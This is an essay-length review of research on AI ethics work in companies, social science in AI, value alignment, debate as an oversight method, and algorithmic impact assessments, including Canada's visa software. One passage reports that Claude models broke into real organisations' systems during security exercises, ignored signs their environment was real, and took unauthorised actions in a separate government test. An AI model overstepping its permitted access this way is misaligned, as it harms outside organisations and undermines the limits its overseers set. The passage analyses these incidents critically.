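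This makes the thesis testable but narrows it to a claim about who decides. Critics might show that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, and the company might then cut both rates to 8%. Moss could call this absorption because nobody compelled the company to act, even though the tool would now reject far fewer qualified people. He could fairly reply that the company is free to reverse the change next year, but a researcher could check whether companies actually do that.

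Nearly all the ethics owners said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. A scandal compels a company less strongly than a court order does, but the companies that created these jobs evidently did not act entirely by choice. In later work, Moss looks to impact assessment as a way to give outsiders more power over companies.

### Evidence since 2020

Ali, Christin and colleagues built directly on the 2019 paper in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022. Many of the people they approached declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice.

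The ethics workers found most of their colleagues agreeable. But product teams put launches first and worked toward targets that ethics work didn't help them meet. The teams also kept reorganising, so ethics workers lost the contacts they depended on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

These obstacles can exist even if nobody believes in meritocracy or the market. An engineer can agree entirely with an ethics worker and still skip the review because the launch is on Friday. Such obstacles are a simpler explanation than those beliefs for much of what Metcalf and colleagues heard, although the researchers might answer that market pressure sets the launch date.

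Ali and colleagues describe the result as "decoupling," a gap between a company's policies, its practices and their outcomes. Policies that are only for show leave products the same, but Moss's thesis implies that companies absorb criticism and change their products in ways they choose.

More recent research gives some support to both accounts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts usually did the work and improvised. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated posts and more routine fairness testing and documentation. These changes would be unlikely if company policies existed only for show. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

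That count measures how widespread the complaint is but not how serious it is. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and the 2019 paper is among those reviewed, so the total partly depends on it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

The review also bears on the prediction about shared blind spots. Many of the studies it covers found that the available tools concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect earlier stages, such as labelling the data and defining the problem, where Moss found many hidden decisions. Many companies share this blind spot, but perhaps because outputs are easier to test rather than because the companies copied one another's response to scandals. On compulsion, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often win support by pointing to existing or expected regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, so an outside rule can evidently help an ethics owner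 before anybody enforces it.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to improve one organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). They concluded that practitioners' resistance to using them was the more pressing problem, which suggests that better tools may not be enough. The study was small, with only five semi-structured interviews alongside informal conversations and observation of meetings.

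In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition has weakened ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, even where the formal structures remain. Frimpong relies on company documents, public statements and reports of controversies. These sources can show that a review board exists and that people resigned, but they seldom show why a company made a particular decision.

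A company that chose to stop its own launch would be evidence against Moss's account of the market and against the finding that launches come first. For example, an AI developer might shelve a major model shortly before release because it had failed the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The ethics owners Moss interviewed mostly had to persuade product teams, whereas in this case a failed test would be enough to stop a release.

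But the company would still have set the standard, run the tests and made the decision. The absorption thesis would still hold on the question of whether outsiders can compel a change. The example extends Moss's argument and is not one of his own.

Such a decision would also be easier than some, because a model that doesn't follow its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. It would be more telling if a company gave up a product that worked as intended and sold well, because the product harmed people who had never used it.

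## The case for studying AI together with its social setting

While technology companies were appointing ethics owners, many engineers were asking social scientists for help with harmful or biased AI. Sloane and Moss (2019) argued in *AI's social sciences deficit*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that these engineers were asking for too little. Mona Sloane was then a research fellow at New York University.

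Sloane and Moss start from evidence that AI is already doing damage. In a passage reprinted by NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, they grant that AI filters spam and may help doctors detect cancer early, but say it can also exacerbate inequality and discrimination. In an extract published by the design consultancy Experientia, they write that AI fails people "in real life" rather than in a lab. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a system is harmless. They therefore object that technologists who wanted help with ethics, safety or alignment were framing social problems only as things to measure in a laboratory or explore in thought experiments. They conclude that engineers should draw on all of social science, including qualitative methods such as interviews and long observation.

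They accept the use of numbers but object to using nothing else. The argument still needs a reason to think that measurement leaves out something important, and Moss's dissertation offers two. The first, familiar from the newspaper project, is that a count doesn't show how researchers chose its categories. The second is that researchers' own position affects what they notice. For example, an engineer who has never needed a visa might regard a wrongful refusal as a small error because the applicant can apply again. An interviewer might learn that the refusal made the applicant miss a sister's wedding. Someone could then count missed weddings, but probably wouldn't have thought to do so before the interview.

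Nobody has properly tested the prediction that help from social scientists makes technology less harmful. A researcher would need to compare similar products developed with and without that help. The ethics owners' experience suggests that a company can listen to social scientists and still change little.

### What safety researchers wanted

Sloane and Moss cite another appeal to social scientists from OpenAI that same year, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Irving and Askell divided value alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, into three problems: defining human values satisfactorily, collecting data about those values, and developing algorithms that learn reliably from the data. They concentrated on the people and left the algorithms to other papers.

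People's answers to questions about their own values are not always reliable. For example, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which summarizes a proposal by Irving and Askell, notes that judgments of how wrong an action is can change depending on whether the question contains the word "morally." Irving and Askell hoped to get better answers through debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having known either fact beforehand.

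The hope is that the most convincing argument in a debate between AI systems will also be true and useful. Irving and Askell suspected that this depends on the judge. A good judge who is shown a mistake will correct it, but a prejudiced one may reward whichever system confirms the prejudice. They proposed having people play the AI debaters to find out how good judges must be, so that the experiments wouldn't have to wait for better models.

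This work calls for people who can design careful experiments. Irving and Askell mention experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, along with neuroscience and law, but not anthropology or sociology. Suppose that 100 judges each decide a debate about whether a loan applicant can afford the repayments, and 85 choose the answer that experts consider right. An experimenter could test whether different instructions raise that number to 92. An ethnographer at the bank couldn't establish that, but might notice that staff have ninety seconds for each case and that applicants have no way to correct a mistake in their records.

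The two pairs agree that training in machine learning is not enough, and both distrust artificial settings. Irving and Askell complain that safety research relies on video games, robotics and simple grid worlds, when some problems may appear only in realistic discussions of contested values. Both pairs also cite *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial analysis systems. Irving and Askell use it to show that a rule about gender depends on software that can recognise gender. Some of the audited systems made errors on up to 34% of Black women but only 1% of white men.

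They differ more over whose values matter. Irving and Askell deliberately limit their discussion to aligning AI with one person, because that is already hard. Inequality and discrimination, however, usually involve people whose interests conflict. Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to persist and suggest that an AI system can usually refrain from acting while people deliberate. That is sensible before an irreversible decision, but it can harm somebody waiting for a loan or a visa.

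Safety researchers also have a good reply to Sloane and Moss, which concerns the algorithms that Irving and Askell set aside. Even if a developer chose the judges fairly, consulted everyone affected and collected excellent data, the trained model might still learn to do something unintended. Somebody has to test the model itself to find this out. Interviewing the judges wouldn't reveal it, and neither would tracing the model back to its labels, as Moss does, because the labels show what people tried to teach the model and not what it learned.

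### Value alignment after the thought experiments

Moss gives value alignment only a few pages of his dissertation. He treats it as one of three overlapping kinds of AI ethics, alongside fairness research and companies' ethics work. He associates it with thought experiments about existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity. In the best known of these, a system told to make as many paper clips as possible decides that people are wasting its raw materials and kills them all.

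The practitioners Moss studied were trying to make products slightly more predictable at narrow tasks. Speculation about rogue machines was peripheral to their work, but it was common in blogs, conference talks and boardrooms, where people asked, for example, who should control an AI system's kill switch. Moss thought research on existential risk was based on the assumption that AI would soon be ubiquitous, powerful and fully autonomous, but he called fully autonomous machine intelligence "still a hypothetical technology."

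This is a believable account of what mattered at a small consultancy in 2018, but it was too narrow as an account of alignment research even then. Irving and Askell were proposing experiments with people, and systems had already learned from human judgments in Atari games and simple robotics tasks. Moss also describes value alignment as making a system work as its designers intended or in accordance with human values, but a system can do the first without the second. For example, a risk score might do exactly what a court ordered and still treat defendants unfairly.

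By 2026 the technology was much less hypothetical. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they worked for many hours without human intervention. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also ignored evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

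Part of this story is about organisations. An outside partner built the exercises, and Anthropic took until August to find one of the incidents, which happened in January. TechSpot quotes the company describing the problem as a "failure of operational security." An ethnographer could ask who was supposed to check the connection and what each company assumed the other had done, which testing a model would not reveal.

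But interviews with staff wouldn't have explained the models' behaviour. Anthropic's researchers restarted one model partway through its task with altered evidence, and found that making its surroundings look more real barely changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. A misconfiguration can't account for everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which testers deliberately connected a Claude model to the internet, and it still took unauthorised actions.

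Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four break-ins, and a more careful model would presumably have done less damage with the same open connection. A study of only the organisations or only the models would therefore have missed one of the causes. The incidents show that Moss's reason for leaving alignment at the margins no longer holds, although they don't support the paper-clip story, since Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. Technical testing also had limits, because Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious.

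### Who decides what counts as harm

Anthropic was assessing its own models. It also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation, but access to records and staff is different from authority to order changes. That authority is central to *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021). An impact assessment studies the effects a project has had, or is likely to have, on people or their surroundings. Governments have long required such studies for roads and pipelines, and several have considered them for software that helps make decisions.

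In this paper, harm is what people actually suffer, and an impact is a measurable stand-in that an institution uses for harm. An environmental assessor might estimate how much a factory would raise the level of a pollutant in a river. That increase is the impact, while the harm is that people fall ill, can't eat what they grow, or stop swimming in the river. Connecting the two takes a chemist, a doctor and perhaps a psychologist, and they can get it wrong. For example, officials once permitted levels of lead exposure that later research linked to effects on children's thinking and behaviour.

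An assessment of a company's impacts can leave out severe harms. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effects on human rights in Myanmar, after critics had accused it of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The assessors found that the company had affected rights such as security, privacy and free expression. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, they never mentioned the refugee crisis, and they mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with something helpful that Facebook had done or might do. The company did remove accounts linked to the military, partly because of the assessment. But Facebook had chosen to commission the study and could choose how to respond to it.

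Whoever chooses how an institution measures harm also decides which harms it will notice. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues call this an ethical choice because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. Engineers tend to use measures they already have, such as differences in error rates between groups. Metcalf and colleagues consider these measures essential but insufficient. They also worry that a company left to interpret a vague rule will gradually define compliance as whatever it already does.

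Metcalf and colleagues also describe a logical difficulty they call the "assessor's regress." Someone needs a list of the important harms to know whether an assessment has found them all, but the way to get that list is to carry out an assessment. More data won't solve this problem. They propose instead that developers, regulators, independent researchers and the people affected should agree on when an assessment is good enough. Affected people often know the harms best and have worked out ways to avoid them, and Metcalf and colleagues say that others should pay them for this expertise.

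Agreement has little effect if the developer can ignore it, so Metcalf and colleagues want a "forum," such as a regulator, that can question the developer, judge its account and require changes or a remedy. In a follow-up, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues add that the public must be able to challenge the forum too, usually in court, or the regulator may drift towards the industry's view. They point out that companies have a reason not to investigate their own products, since they may be liable for dangers they knew about.

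American courts mostly deal with injuries to individuals. Robert Williams could sue over facial recognition in Detroit because the police had wrongly arrested him, but he couldn't have sued merely because the system's training data were biased against people like him. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) suggest that compulsory assessments could help by giving the public a right to see and contest a developer's documents. A court could then rule that an assessment was inadequate without having to recognise a new kind of injury.

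### Canada's visa system

For several years, Canada has required government departments to complete an assessment questionnaire about any automated system that helps them make decisions. The score determines which safeguards they need. In 2021 Metcalf and colleagues agreed with Canadian critics that scored yes-or-no answers were a shallow form of accountability. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how the questionnaire worked for software that sorts applications for temporary visas.

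The immigration department's assessment gave the software a "moderate" overall impact, the second of four levels, and "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. The department reasoned that the software can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on each application. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer.

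Das and colleagues compared this with posts on five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. One post described a traveller who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds after reporting C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another came from a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. One application had already failed, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Other applicants compared waiting times, and one noted that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. People can apply again after a refusal, but for the pregnant woman a later approval could come after the birth.

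The case fits the distinction between harm and impact well. Waiting mattered a great deal to these applicants, and the official rating barely reflected it. It is much less clear that the software caused the waiting. The posts rarely mention the software, officers make the refusals, and a rise in applications or a shortage of staff could explain the delays. Metcalf and colleagues define an impact by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Das and colleagues have no such comparison, so they cannot even rule out that the software shortened the average wait.

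The evidence is also thin. Only about 5% of roughly 3,200 posts, or around 160, concerned temporary visas specifically, and Das and colleagues don't claim that the posters represent applicants in general.

An average could still mislead. Suppose every applicant used to wait 200 days. The software cuts this to 120 days for the 80% with routine cases, but the other 20% now wait 270. The average falls to 150 days, so the department can truthfully report a 25% improvement even though one applicant in five is worse off. Das and colleagues give no such figures, but they make the related point that this kind of sorting mostly speeds up cases that were already simple. Applicants with routine cases and those without would have good reason to disagree about whether the software was a success. Metcalf and colleagues put a lot of weight on consensus, but consensus seems unlikely to settle a dispute like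 this one, so a regulator would have to decide who should bear the delay.

Canada's arrangements only partly provide such a regulator. The rules require the department to assess its software and get an outside review, which is more than most companies have to do. But when the reviewers, from the National Research Council, recommended trying more complex models, the department kept its simpler ones because they were easier to explain. That was probably a good decision, but it shows that the department did not have to follow the reviewers' recommendations.

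### Cost, speed and usefulness to engineers

Irving and Askell call people "slow and expensive" compared with computers as a source of training data. Fieldwork is even slower. Moss spent a year at one laboratory, and an AI developer can now release several models in that time. Environmental assessments, which Metcalf and colleagues take as a precedent, may employ biologists, chemists, archaeologists and ethnographers on a single project. A small company could hardly afford such a team for every update.

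Institutions usually change more slowly than models, though. If an ethnographer found that a visa office treated delay as harmless, the finding could remain useful through several versions of the office's software. Cheaper methods exist, but they can provide less evidence. Das and colleagues collected their posts in a single day, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions or find out how the software had sorted anyone's application.

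Engineers may also object that they can't do much with a finding such as "waiting disrupts families." Somebody has to turn it into a requirement, perhaps that the department publish waiting times by nationality or let applicants flag a date they can't move. Social scientists often leave this work to others. The requirement then becomes another proxy, like a measure of ethics in staff reviews. For example, officials who promise to decide 95% of cases within 200 days might hurriedly refuse the difficult ones. Metcalf and colleagues accept that this can happen with any measure, and want assessors to keep checking measures against people's experience, which is reasonable but adds to the cost.

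There is also evidence that a quantitative audit alone can change products. Raji and Buolamwini returned to the companies named in *Gender Shades* a year later and found that their systems were significantly less biased than those of companies the audit had left out. The auditors had no legal power and had not spent months observing work inside the companies. Their method suited the problem because an outsider can count the errors a facial analysis system makes on dark-skinned women. It would have been much less useful against a system that recognised everyone equally well and helped the police follow peaceful protesters. An audit is probably the better use of a limited budget when people already agree on what the harm looks like, but when they don't, it makes sense to pay for interviews before deciding what to count.
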